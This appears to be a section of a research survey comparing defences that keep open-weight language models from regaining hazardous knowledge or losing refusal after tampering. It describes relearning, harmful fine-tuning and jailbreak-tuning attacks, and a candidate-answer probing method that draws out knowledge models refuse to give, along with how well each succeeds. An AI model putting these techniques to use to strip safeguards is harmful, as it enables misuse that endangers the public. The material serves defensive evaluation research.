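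This report classifies each method by what its training loop simulates. If the loop runs several steps of fine-tuning and then scores the model, the method counts as meta-learning. If the simulated attack is a single step or a bounded disturbance, it counts as adversarial training. Methods that simulate no attack count as activation noising when the forget loss acts on hidden states, and as specialised objectives when it acts on outputs or directly on the weights. Pruning covers methods that remove parts of the network. Under this rule, TAR and self-destructing models are meta-learning, Booster and Mask2Shield are adversarial training, and RMU is activation noising. The weight-space regularisation that Siddiqui and colleagues propose does not obviously fit any of the five families, but under this rule it counts as a specialised objective.

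The rule makes the labels consistent, but the families are still not independent. SAM is added to another forget loss, and Fan and colleagues found that it improved resistance when they combined it with NPO, gradient difference or RMU. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns a gradient into a change of weights, also affects the results. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) keeps the forget losses the same and compares optimisers that adjust each weight separately with ones that treat each weight matrix as a unit. After relearning on a tenth of the forget set, less of the forgotten text was recoverable with the matrix-level optimisers for every loss tested. Two research groups could therefore report different results for "RMU" because of a component that neither regards as part of the method.

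Testing the components separately would settle such disagreements. Researchers could combine each of two forget losses, such as NPO and RMU, with each of three simulated-attacker settings (none, SAM or a 64-step loop) and each of two optimisers. Differences between the twelve resulting models could then be traced to specific components. The test should still include the complete methods, because components can depend on one another. For example, TAR's loop works much better after Random Mapping than without it.

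A benchmark also has to respect whether a method aims at refusal or at ignorance, and some families contain methods of both kinds.

| Family | Forget data | Simulated attack | Extra computation | What it aims to protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | A sample for scoring neurons | None | Very little: one consumer graphics card for selective pruning | Ignorance |
| Specialised objectives | Text or answers to forget | None | About that of ordinary fine-tuning, plus a frozen copy for NPO | Ignorance |
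| Activation noising | Hazardous text or harmful answers | None | About that of ordinary fine-tuning, often plus a frozen copy | Ignorance (RMU, Random Mapping); refusal (RepNoise, rerouting) |
| Adversarial training | Hazardous text or harmful requests | One step, or a bounded disturbance | Two gradients of the forget loss per update for SAM, three gradients in all for Booster, several inner steps for LAT | Ignorance (SAM); refusal (Booster, LAT, Mask2Shield) |
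| Meta-learning | Hazardous text or harmful answers, with some held out | Whole fine-tuning runs | About 48,000 simulated steps on eight large processors for TAR | Either |

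## What existing comparisons cover and leave out

Several research groups have compared many defences on the same tests, and three of these comparisons include four of the five families. Their results do not combine into one ranking because some tests measure whether removed knowledge comes back, others measure whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests, and few methods have been tested for both.

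### Tests of removed knowledge

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Every method used the same 1,600 passages from the WMDP forget set, with up to 1,600 passages of Wikitext as the retain set. Che and colleagues saved eight versions of the model during each training run and added the TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released, for a total of 65 models.

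They attacked the models in eleven ways. Five left the weights unchanged and searched for prompts that draw out the missing knowledge. The other six tampered with the model: two disturbed its internal activations, one pruned it, and three fine-tuned it, one of them on harmless text only. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples.

The table shows the version of each method that did best before any attack. The conversation score is MT-Bench, rescaled from 0 to 1. PB&J unlearns by projecting activations, which makes it most similar to activation noising.

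| Method | Family | WMDP before attack | WMDP after the worst tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 70% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | Specialised objective | 25% | 67% | 0.13 |
| ELM | Specialised objective | 24% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | Activation noising | 26% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RepNoise | Activation noising | 29% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Rerouting | Activation noising | 26% | 66% | 0.76 |
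| PB&J | Activation noising | 31% | 64% | 0.78 |
| RMU with LAT | Noising plus adversarial training | 32% | 64% | 0.71 |
| TAR | Meta-learning | 28% | 36% | 0.12 |

Seven of the eight models regained between 31 and 47 points, while TAR regained only 8. But the TAR model could barely hold a conversation, and Che and colleagues call its resistance unremarkable for that reason. The gradient difference model was just as incoherent, yet fine-tuning still brought its score back to 67%. Incoherence alone therefore does not make a model hard to retrain, and TAR's simulated attacks probably contributed to its resistance.

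Che and colleagues also rank the methods by an "unlearning score", measured before any attack, which rewards removal and penalises lost utility. Rerouting ranks first and TAR last, even though the attacks then recovered the least from TAR.

This comparison covers four families, but it represents two of them with a single method each. The only adversarial training method is LAT, which Che and colleagues added to RMU without any improvement. LAT does not simulate changes to the weights during training, so its failure against fine-tuning is little evidence about SAM or Booster, which do. The only meta-learning method is TAR, and pruning is used only as an attack. The comparison also uses only one base model and one target, and the researchers warn that other models may behave differently.

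Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, covered more defences with a single kind of attack. They ran five versions of a relearning attack, from gentle to aggressive, on ten earlier defences, repeated the attack with three random seeds, and counted the steps until the model scored above 60% on WMDP's biology questions.

Under the gentlest version TAR looked excellent. It scored 31% after 510 steps, when NPO had reached 51% and RMU 56%, and ELM had passed 60% after only 120. The order changes little if we take the version that worked fastest against each defence, but the distances shrink:

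| Defence | Average steps to recovery, fastest version |
|---|---|
| TAR | 66 |
| Gradient difference | 50 |
| NPO with SAM | 43 |
| NPO | 40 |
| RepNoise | 30 |
| RMU | 23 |
| Rerouting | 23 |
| ELM | 20 |
| No defence | 10 |

This is the closest thing to a ranking of four families on one test, but it is of little use to a developer. The best of these defences lasted only 46 steps longer than the worst, and Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars. With three seeds, the gap between NPO and NPO with SAM is also well within the variation between runs. The entry that lasted longest, at 126 steps, was a model whose developers had filtered its pretraining data, but it was a different model from the rest and had a different starting score.

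The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that NPO with SAM matches TAR's robustness with far less overhead. In this test, NPO with SAM was less robust than TAR, with 43 steps against TAR's 66 and a score of 46% against TAR's 31% under the gentlest attack. A developer might still prefer NPO with SAM because TAR requires a lot of computation and makes the model much less fluent.

Rosati and colleagues left out pruning, and their main results give each defence's WMDP scores but not how much it damaged the model's other abilities. The starting scores also differed, from 20% for ELM to 34% for SimNPO, so attacks had to raise some models' scores more than others. They were mainly interested in a new method, SpecDef, which rescales weight matrices so that the model's answers stay the same but fine-tuning breaks down. It stopped every ordinary attack they tried when the rescaling was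 strong enough. They then proved that an attacker who understands the method can restore normal training by enlarging the model, and that the resources this takes grow only linearly.

### Tests of refusal

*TamperBench*, which Saad Hossain and colleagues presented at the KDD conference in August 2026, measures models' compliance with harmful requests rather than their knowledge. It covers 21 models with up to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral series. Five are defended variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defences' designers released.

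Each model was tested against nine attacks. Four are plain fine-tuning, on harmful or harmless data and with or without LoRA. Another fine-tunes in several languages. Three are kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with prompts like those people use to trick hosted models. The last perturbs the model's internal representations without changing its weights. For every pair of model and attack, a search program tried 40 configurations and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth.

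That condition matters because attacks chosen only for making a model comply tend to break it, and a broken model may agree to help with a weapon but is unlikely to be of much use. Without the condition, the worst full fine-tuning attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

The worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Among the five defended variants, only TAR lowered the worst case substantially, by 0.12. Its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, which extends rerouting, lowered the average StrongREJECT score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made almost no difference against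 malicious attacks.

A released model lets researchers test a defence as its designers built it, but only on one starting model. Hossain and colleagues therefore also re-implemented seven defences and applied each to three starting models, using the settings from the original papers for models of that size.

| Defence | Result under malicious attacks |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Average compliance within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
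| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Average compliance of at least 0.70 on the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro scores fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 |
| TAR | Average compliance down from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two |

No defence withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's other abilities. TAR gave a small benefit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but not on two other models, so comparisons on a single base model can mislead. The original settings may also suit some defences badly, because several designers had weaker attackers in mind. Hossain and colleagues retuned two of the defences, but neither survived the full-strength attack.

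An earlier *TamperBench* abstract describes a defence called Triplet as often the most robust and the best at preserving capability. The abstract of the KDD version omits that claim and reports that current defences largely fail.

Hossain and colleagues say they study refusal rather than lack of knowledge. Their toolkit could test models that have lost knowledge, but the published results don't include RMU, NPO or ELM. They also omit RepNoise, which was designed to resist this kind of attack. Pruning isn't tested as either a defence or an attack. Two of the seven re-implemented methods fit none of the five families. CTRL curates the training data, and RSN-Tune trains only neurons associated with safety.

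### Tests of unlearning without an attacker

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), the largest effort to standardise unlearning research, is a toolkit for removing private or copyrighted text as well as harmful knowledge. It brings together nine unlearning algorithms and three existing benchmarks, and comes with more than 450 trained models.

Their comparison of methods uses TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Experimenters first train a model on all the authors and then make it unlearn some of them. Because the authors are invented, no model can have learned about them in pretraining, so the experimenters can also train a reference model that has never seen the forgotten ones. An ideal method would produce a model just like the reference.

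Dorna and colleagues gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials and evaluated the results with ten metrics in three groups: forgetting ($M$), privacy ($P$) and utility ($U$). Privacy here means that nobody can tell from the model's probabilities whether it once trained on the forgotten text. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of the three is low:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{U}}$$

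SimNPO came first with 0.53, just ahead of RMU with 0.52. The reference model scored only 0.58. Gradient difference came last with 0.009, although it had by far the highest score for forgetting.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
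| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

Gradient difference ranks poorly because it forgets too much: it makes the forgotten answers so improbable that an observer can tell someone tried to erase them. That is a failure for someone who has asked a company to delete their data. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of pathogens has no reason to mind, and might well choose NPO over SimNPO from the same table. The ranking is about privacy, so it doesn't show which methods defend best against misuse.

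Dorna and colleagues also tested the metrics themselves, which few others had done. They trained 30 models with the target knowledge and 30 without, and checked how reliably each metric told the two groups apart. Then they checked whether a metric's verdict survived relearning. Let $m^a$ be a model's score before retraining on the forget set and $m^b$ its score afterwards, with subscripts for the reference model and the unlearned one:

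$$R = \min\!\left(\frac{m^a_{\text{ref}} - m^b_{\text{ref}}}{m^a_{\text{unl}} - m^b_{\text{unl}}},\; 1\right)$$

If retraining raises the reference model's score by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, $R$ is 0.5. The unlearned model gained twice as much as a model that was new to the material, so it had probably kept some knowledge that the metric failed to detect. The most reliable metric overall was extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest correctly. It distinguished the two groups well (0.92, where 1 is perfect) and had an $R$ of 0.68. Truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, distinguished them slightly better but had an $R$ of only 0.43.

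*OpenUnlearning* uses relearning attacks only to check its metrics, and its ranking of methods includes no scores after an attack. The ranking also covers two families. RMU represents activation noising, and the other seven methods are all specialised objectives. None of the nine algorithms in the published toolkit simulates an attacker. Outside researchers can contribute methods, so the code may have changed since the paper.

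### Wider in one direction

Later comparisons mostly extend this work in one respect each. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked more methods. They applied fourteen unlearning methods to three sizes of Llama 3, then retrained the models on 20 forgotten TOFU examples. Every method lost a substantial part of its effect, including on forgotten answers outside those 20 examples.

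Their explanation is that the methods stop in much the same place. For a correct token $y$, define the margin as

$$m = \log p(y) - \log \max_{v \neq y} p(v)$$

where $v$ runs over all other tokens. The margin is positive when the correct token is the model's first choice and falls as some wrong token becomes more likely. Yin and colleagues measured it at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, it ended above the margin of a reference model that had never seen the answers. For a method with a brake like NPO's, the likely reason is that the pressure to forget fades while training on the retain set keeps holding related answers up. Where a method stopped on this scale also predicted how easily an attacker could undo it.

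Yin and colleagues then added a loss that keeps pushing the margin down. Across all tests, average overlap with the forgotten answers after relearning fell from 0.41 to 0.18, though the models lost some utility on the retain set. If they are right about the cause, the many methods tested on TOFU are less varied than they seem, and adding a fifteenth of the same kind would teach us little. But invented authors that a model learned in a brief fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than biology it learned throughout pretraining, and they did not test hazardous knowledge.

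*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on models that process images as well as text, using a benchmark about people's profiles and pictures. Two methods tied for the highest overall score: gradient difference, which produced the most forgetting, and MIP-Editor, which preserved more utility. Gradient difference had come last in *OpenUnlearning*. The two studies used different models, data and scoring, so neither result refutes the other, but either one alone would mislead a reader about the method.

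This comparison also includes MANU, the closest method to pruning as a defence, which edits only the neurons associated with the target knowledge. Chen and colleagues ran it on the same benchmark as NPO and RMU. Their evaluation includes relearning and quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits, but leaves out methods that train against simulated tampering.

Other papers test a wider range of questions or prompts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests forgotten facts indirectly, through six patterns of reasoning. For instance, a model may no longer give a person's nationality but still name the continent their country is in. One method cut accuracy by 64% on questions that chain two facts together, but by only 28% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. Qian and colleagues tried three ways of recovering the knowledge, none of which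 involves fine-tuning. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tests RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad against three jailbreaks on WMDP. Both papers are useful for assessing hosted models, but an attacker who has the weights can do more.

The most recent work covering several families is by Proud and Fram (November 2026). Besides RMU, they tried RepNoise and NPO on Perl, and they tested four methods that locate a target in a model's weights or features and edit only that part. These localised edits, which are closely related to pruning, either failed to beat untargeted baselines or gave inconclusive results when compared with edits at random places.

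Proud and Fram warn against using their Perl runs to compare methods at equal computation. They tracked how far the probability of correct Perl answers had fallen. When the RepNoise runs crossed a fixed threshold for this drop, the models had lost 76% to 93% of their working programs, while NPO runs that passed the same threshold had lost only 8% to 15%. RMU had a different threshold. Attacking the models at those points would have meant comparing a model that could hardly program in Perl with one that still programmed well.

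### Coverage by family

The table shows which of the five families each of the main comparisons covers. It groups methods by the attack they simulate, so T-Vaccine and ReFAT, which train the model against disturbances to its internal states, count as adversarial training. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with irrelevant text and counts as a specialised objective.

| Comparison | What the test measures | Pruning | Specialised objectives | Activation noising | Adversarial training | Meta-learning |
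|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Hazardous biology after eleven attacks | As an attack only | Gradient difference, ELM | RMU, RepNoise, rerouting, PB&J | LAT, added to RMU | TAR |
| Rosati and colleagues | Hazardous biology after relearning | None | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, ELM | RMU, RepNoise, rerouting | SAM, added to NPO | TAR |
| *TamperBench* | Refusal after nine attacks | None | SDD | Rerouting, CRL | Booster, T-Vaccine, LAT, ReFAT | TAR |
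| Dorna and colleagues | Invented authors, no attack in the ranking | None | Seven methods, including NPO and SimNPO | RMU | None | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Personal profiles with images | MANU, a close relative | Gradient difference, NPO and others | RMU | None | None |
| Proud and Fram | Perl and simple facts | Localised edits, in separate tests | NPO, SimNPO | RMU, RepNoise | Hardened refusal only | None |

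No comparison published up to November 2026 appears to include all five families, so the statement by Casper and colleagues that nobody has thoroughly compared them still holds. They were well placed to make it, since Stephen Casper also worked on Che's comparison and on *TamperBench*. However, studies have repeatedly compared two of the families, specialised objectives and activation noising, under attack and on the same data. None has compared pruning with TAR or any other method that simulates tampering.

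Meta-learning is the other family that existing comparisons cover poorly. Every comparison that includes a meta-learning method includes only TAR. None of the methods that Casper and colleagues list as meta-learning seems to appear in the table. The evidence for the claim that meta-learning resists tampering but ruins the model is therefore about one method, and in two of the three comparisons it comes at least partly from a model that other people trained and released.

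Existing comparisons also leave out some attacks. Casper and colleagues list several ways of weakening a model's safeguards that nobody has yet studied adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training. These include merging two models and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

### Why the results do not add up

The rows of the table are hard to combine into one ranking, mainly because research on unlearning and research on harmful fine-tuning use different targets, data and baselines. This makes it hard to rank two methods indirectly by comparing each with the same third method.

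*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* is a typical comparison of unlearning methods. Its forget sets are WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, plus a collection of twentieth-century events and their dates. Its baselines are NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, each with optional additions such as SAM. The simulated attacker retrains the model on 80% of the forgotten facts, and the test covers the other 20%, so that a higher score reflects recovered knowledge rather than facts taught during retraining.

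Papers on harmful fine-tuning start with a model that refuses harmful requests and an attacker who trains it on harmful questions and answers, often from the BeaverTails dataset. The baselines are usually RepNoise, TAR, Booster or a relative of Vaccine, and the score is the share or quality of harmful answers. However, Hossain and colleagues compared the original evaluations of TAR, Vaccine, rerouting and LAT and found that no two shared any of three common safety tests.

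A single paper may test defences against both harmful fine-tuning and relearning without comparing the same set of methods on each. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) introduces a defence called BECON and compares it with TAR and RepNoise on harmful fine-tuning, but with NPO on relearning. No baseline appears in both tests, so the paper can show that BECON is versatile but not how TAR and NPO compare. Similarly, Rosati and colleagues tested ten defences against relearning but only TAR and RepNoise against harmful fine-tuning. Che and colleagues ran a second experiment on refusal, using nine models that others had already trained, none of which was among the 65 from which they had removed biology knowledge. They found that all the safety-tuned models among the nine were vulnerable to tampering.

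Some researchers see the division as a matter of principle. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* aims to stop a model from acquiring a particular ability. It contrasts this aim with that of RepNoise, TAR and similar defences, which it describes as mainly preserving refusal and general safety training. That description fits Booster, but it fits TAR less well, because TAR has separate versions for refusal and for hazardous knowledge.

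Che's comparison and *TamperBench* both include TAR and rerouting, so these methods are the obvious way to link the two. In both, TAR resisted tampering better than rerouting but did far more damage to the model. That agreement is mildly encouraging, but each comparison used a different version of TAR, and there is no way to convert between a WMDP score of 36% and a StrongREJECT score of 0.76.

Adapting a method to a test designed for another kind may also put it at a disadvantage. RepNoise and rerouting began as defences against harmful answers, but Che and colleagues applied them to passages from biology papers. The two methods scored 65% and 66% after attack, which could reflect a weakness of activation noising or just a poor fit between the loss and the new data. RMU, which was developed for such passages, did better, with a lower score of 57%.

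For many pairs of methods, no third method has been compared with both in tests similar enough to rank the pair indirectly. A developer with a modest budget might want to choose between Booster and NPO with SAM, two forms of adversarial training that cost about the same. *TamperBench* includes the first, and Rosati and colleagues tested the second. To find out which protects a model better, somebody would have to apply both to the same model, using the same harmful material, and then test each for compliance and for knowledge after the same attack.

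## Measuring whether an ability has been removed

A model may refuse a question even when it retains the knowledge needed to answer, and it may still guess after that knowledge has been removed. Compliance and knowledge therefore need separate tests, and the wording of a question largely determines which of the two a test measures.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two ordinary safety-trained models on the WMDP questions in two formats: multiple choice, with four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, and open-ended, with no options. Llama-3.1-8B refused about 10% of the time on the open-ended version, and it refused some questions on most attempts. On the multiple-choice version it almost never refused, even for those questions, and it answered them correctly about as often as the questions it never refused.

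The instruction to reply with a letter affected refusals more than the options did. On questions that Llama usually refused, the estimated probability of a refusal fell from about 0.5 with only the question and options in the prompt to about 0.05 with the instruction added. A WMDP score is therefore a fair measure of knowledge but gives almost no information about refusal, so Epifantsev and colleagues recommend asking open questions as well.

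StrongREJECT has a different weakness, because its single score combines refusal with answer quality. A model that refuses half of all harmful requests and answers the rest perfectly scores 0.5, and so does a model that never refuses but gives answers that are half as specific and convincing. In *TamperBench*, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks and the eight-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The small model looks more tamper-resistant mostly because its answers are vaguer.

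A defence that makes a model less capable can earn the same undeserved credit. TAR's lower score is at least partly genuine, since its model still refused 38% of requests after malicious attacks, against 10% for the undefended model, but this is clear only when the parts of the score are reported separately. A single score can also penalise a method for failing at a task it was not designed to do. RMU removes hazardous knowledge but does not target refusal, so it would do little about harmful requests on other subjects. Booster protects refusal and would not be expected to lower a WMDP score.

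### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities

Proud and Fram's Perl runs are part of a larger set of experiments on public models with 67 million to eight billion parameters. Besides Perl, they tried to remove facts about geography, film directors and fiction. None of this material is dangerous, so they could train on it directly and check the answers exactly.

The second half of their criterion caps the worst score on the removed ability. With the rounding term that the earlier version left out, it reads

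$$\max_{a \in A(B),\; f \in F} M_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau$$

where "cast" means rounding the weights to the precision in which people will run the model. No method that Proud and Fram tested met the whole criterion.

Changing the question format was enough to defeat some defenses, without any training. Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if someone removed the refusal. Both copies refused all 159 held-out questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. A much smaller model then proposed candidate answers, for instance Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, and the defended models answered a yes-or-no question about each one. When the right answer was among the candidates, the defended models picked it 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

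The knowledge had survived, but an attacker would have gained little from it. Over all 159 facts, including those with no correct candidate answer, the defended models were right 83.7% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the small model's majority answer. Any test format that supplies candidate answers needs a baseline like this.

Models edited with RMU also recognised facts they failed to recall. In the eight runs that edited the deepest layer tried, the models ranked the true completion first for only 47% to 60% of facts. Ranking the candidates by the probability of "yes" still put the true answer first for every fact. These edits already exceeded the limits on damage to other abilities, which ruled out stronger edits.

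A third experiment is harder to interpret. Proud and Fram removed refusal from five models that had a defence against this kind of attack, then asked them who had directed various invented films. The models named the right director in 0% to 46% of cases, compared with 57% to 61% for models without the defence. When ranking four possible directors, the defended models still put the right one first in 94% to 99% of cases. But the naming and ranking tests used different films, and the attack was tuned to remove refusal while keeping recognition high. Nobody tried to recover the missing answers, so the low naming scores may reflect damage from the attack as much as any lasting effect of the defence.

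### Working programs

Recognizing a correct answer is a poor test of a skill such as programming, because someone who wants a program needs one that runs. Proud and Fram gave the models 33 Perl problems with four attempts at each, and ran every program against a set of tests. The probability that a model assigns to a correct solution was a poor guide to whether it could still write working programs, although this probability takes less computation to measure and researchers can track it throughout training. As the previous section described, the same fall in probability went with the loss of most working programs under RepNoise and very few under NPO. A likely reason is that one wrong token can break a program, whereas a small drop spread over every token lowers the average but may leave the model's top choice at each position unchanged.

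The model's ability to write Perl also disappeared abruptly. In a run that applied RMU to all 36 layers, 93.9% of its programs worked at the start. At step 367, 60 of 132 still worked (45.5%), but at step 373 only 15 did (11.4%). This was a single run, but in all eight RepNoise runs of another experiment, the model also lost a good part of its remaining ability in one step.

Such drops make it hard to compare methods at equal levels of removal. If the comparison is set at half the Perl ability removed, one method may have no model at that point, or may have had one for only a few steps between two saved copies. The drops are also weak evidence that the ability has been removed. After many of the broad edits, the models produced empty or truncated output, and a model that stops halfway through a program fails the tests even if its Perl ability is intact. After edits to a single layer, the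 failed programs were still recognisable Perl.

### Changes that vanish on saving

Researchers usually train with 32-bit numbers and publish in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps between two and three significant digits. Near 0.0123, for example, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart. If unlearning moves such a weight by less than half that gap, saving the model in bf16 rounds it back to its old value. A change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight can be lost in this rounding.

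Saving a model can undo gentle unlearning. In Proud and Fram's early runs with SimNPO and with reversed training, the probability of correct Perl fell 2.3 to 7.2 times as far in the model under training as in the saved copy. *ReLearn* (2025) reports a related effect for private information, where converting from another 16-bit format to bf16 reduced the measured forgetting by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO.

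Rounding can also weaken a relearning attack. Proud and Fram ran attacks of different strengths on a model that had lost its Perl ability. After the gentlest attack, saving the model in bf16 erased 82% of the recovered ability, though with a wide margin of error. Almost all of the ability recovered by the stronger attacks survived rounding, so rounding is no defence. A tester who tries only gentle attacks and measures the saved model could wrongly conclude that rounding prevents relearning.

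Evaluators have to run the released file to see what it does, because counting the weights that changed does not show whether an ability has been removed either. When Proud and Fram saved eight models that they had fine-tuned to stop refusing, 37% to 41% of the intended weight changes were lost, but the number of harmful requests that each model complied with, out of 200, shifted by at most eight.

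### When a failed attack means something

When a recovery attack fails, the ability may be gone or the attack may just be weak. Proud and Fram faced this problem with their localised edits, one of which lowered accuracy on film directors from 0.90 to about 0.68 before it damaged neighbouring facts. They did not attack the edited model because the same attacks had recovered less than half of what RMU removed from a comparison model, so a failure would not have shown whether the ability was gone.

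Models edited with another method, PISCES, did resist recovery better than comparable RMU models. Proud and Fram then applied the same kind of edit to randomly chosen features, and several of those models also resisted recovery, although they had lost less of the ability to begin with. Without this comparison, PISCES would have looked like a promising tamper-resistant method, but its resistance may come from the form of the edit rather than from finding the right features.

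Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training cannot yet support the safety case for an open-weight release by itself. They tested small models and used stand-ins such as Perl for dangerous abilities, so their conclusion may not hold for a dangerous workflow in a much larger model.

### Looking for knowledge inside the model

Asking in more formats can reveal surviving knowledge, but nobody can try every format. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) examines the hidden states directly. It uses activation patching, which copies one model's hidden states into another mid-computation and measures how the output changes.

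Their method uses three models. The full model has learned about all the invented authors in TOFU, the reference model never saw the ones to be forgotten, and the unlearned model is the one under test. All three read the same question and answer. First, Lee and colleagues copy the reference model's hidden states at layer $l$ into the full model and record how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Call this $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$. A large value means that the full model holds knowledge at that layer which the reference model lacks. They then do the same with the unlearned model's hidden states to get $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$. The share erased at the layer, and the score for the whole model on that question, are

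$$e_l = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l}{\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l},\, 0,\, 1\right), \qquad \text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l\, e_l}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l}$$

where the sums run over layers with $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$ above 0.05. UDS stands for Unlearning Depth Score. If the reference model's states lower the log-probability by 1.3 and the unlearned model's by 0.3, about 23% of the knowledge at that layer is gone. A score of 1 means erasure down to the reference model's level, and 0 means that everything is still there.

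Lee and colleagues compared UDS with 19 other metrics, using an extended version of *OpenUnlearning*'s test. Faithfulness is again how well a metric tells models with the target knowledge from models without it. For robustness, they used 150 models produced by eight unlearning methods, and kept those that had at least 80% of their utility left and that the metric counted as unlearned. They then compressed each model to four-bit weights, or retrained it on the forgotten material for one pass. If compression changes a metric from $m$ to $m'$, its stability is

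$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}$$

so a change from 0.6 to 0.4 gives 0.8. The earlier test penalised a metric only when it showed more knowledge after the change. Lee and colleagues penalise movement both ways, since compression can garble a model's answers and make it look more forgetful. For relearning, they compare the metric's change on the unlearned model with its change on the reference model.

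| Metric | What it uses | Faithfulness | Stability under relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | Hidden states, read by the full model | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Logit lens | Hidden states, converted directly into words | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Extraction strength | How much of an answer the model needs as a hint | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Truth ratio | Probabilities of right and wrong answers | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
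| ROUGE | Word overlap between generated and correct answers | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| CKA | Similarity of hidden states to the reference model's | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

UDS ranks first, and extraction strength performs best among the metrics that need only the model's output. CKA ranks last even though it uses the model's internal states, because unlearning can rearrange hidden states without removing anything. The logit lens can go wrong for the same reason. On one question, it measured 80% erasure, while UDS measured 21% because the full model's later layers could still decode the rearranged states.

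UDS also detects when unlearning has only taught a model to refuse. One of the eight methods trains the model to reply "I don't know". A model trained this way scored only 0.08 on average, so it still had nearly all the knowledge. It scored much higher, 0.62, on yes-or-no questions, perhaps because "I don't know" contradicts a plain yes more directly than it contradicts a name or a book title.

These results come from TOFU and a model with one billion parameters. The method also needs a reference model, which a developer rarely has for knowledge from pretraining. Lee and colleagues found that the second step alone ranks the 150 models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.994), but it doesn't show how close any of them is to complete erasure. The evidence is weaker for tamper resistance, because the relearning test shows only that the score itself is stable. Before using UDS in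 place of an attack, a benchmark would have to check whether models with high scores take longer to recover.

### Inserted knowledge and pretrained knowledge

TOFU provides a reference model because its experimenters insert the knowledge themselves by fine-tuning. *PULSE* (2025) points out that TOFU and MUSE, a benchmark built on Harry Potter books and BBC news, both test only knowledge gained through fine-tuning. Hazardous knowledge normally comes from pretraining, where it appears in many documents alongside much other material.

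The difference may be large. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest, so that correct answers had to come from knowledge still in the weights. The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original after the same retraining:

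$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the remaining facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the remaining facts}}$$

Three of their datasets contained pretrained knowledge: the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and WMDP questions without near-duplicates. The fourth consisted of random birth years for invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate on pretrained knowledge was at least 88% for every method that lowered retain-set accuracy by no more than 5%. The rate on the birth years remained high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Guessing among four options would give a rate of about 25% if the original model were always right, so little had come back after those two methods.

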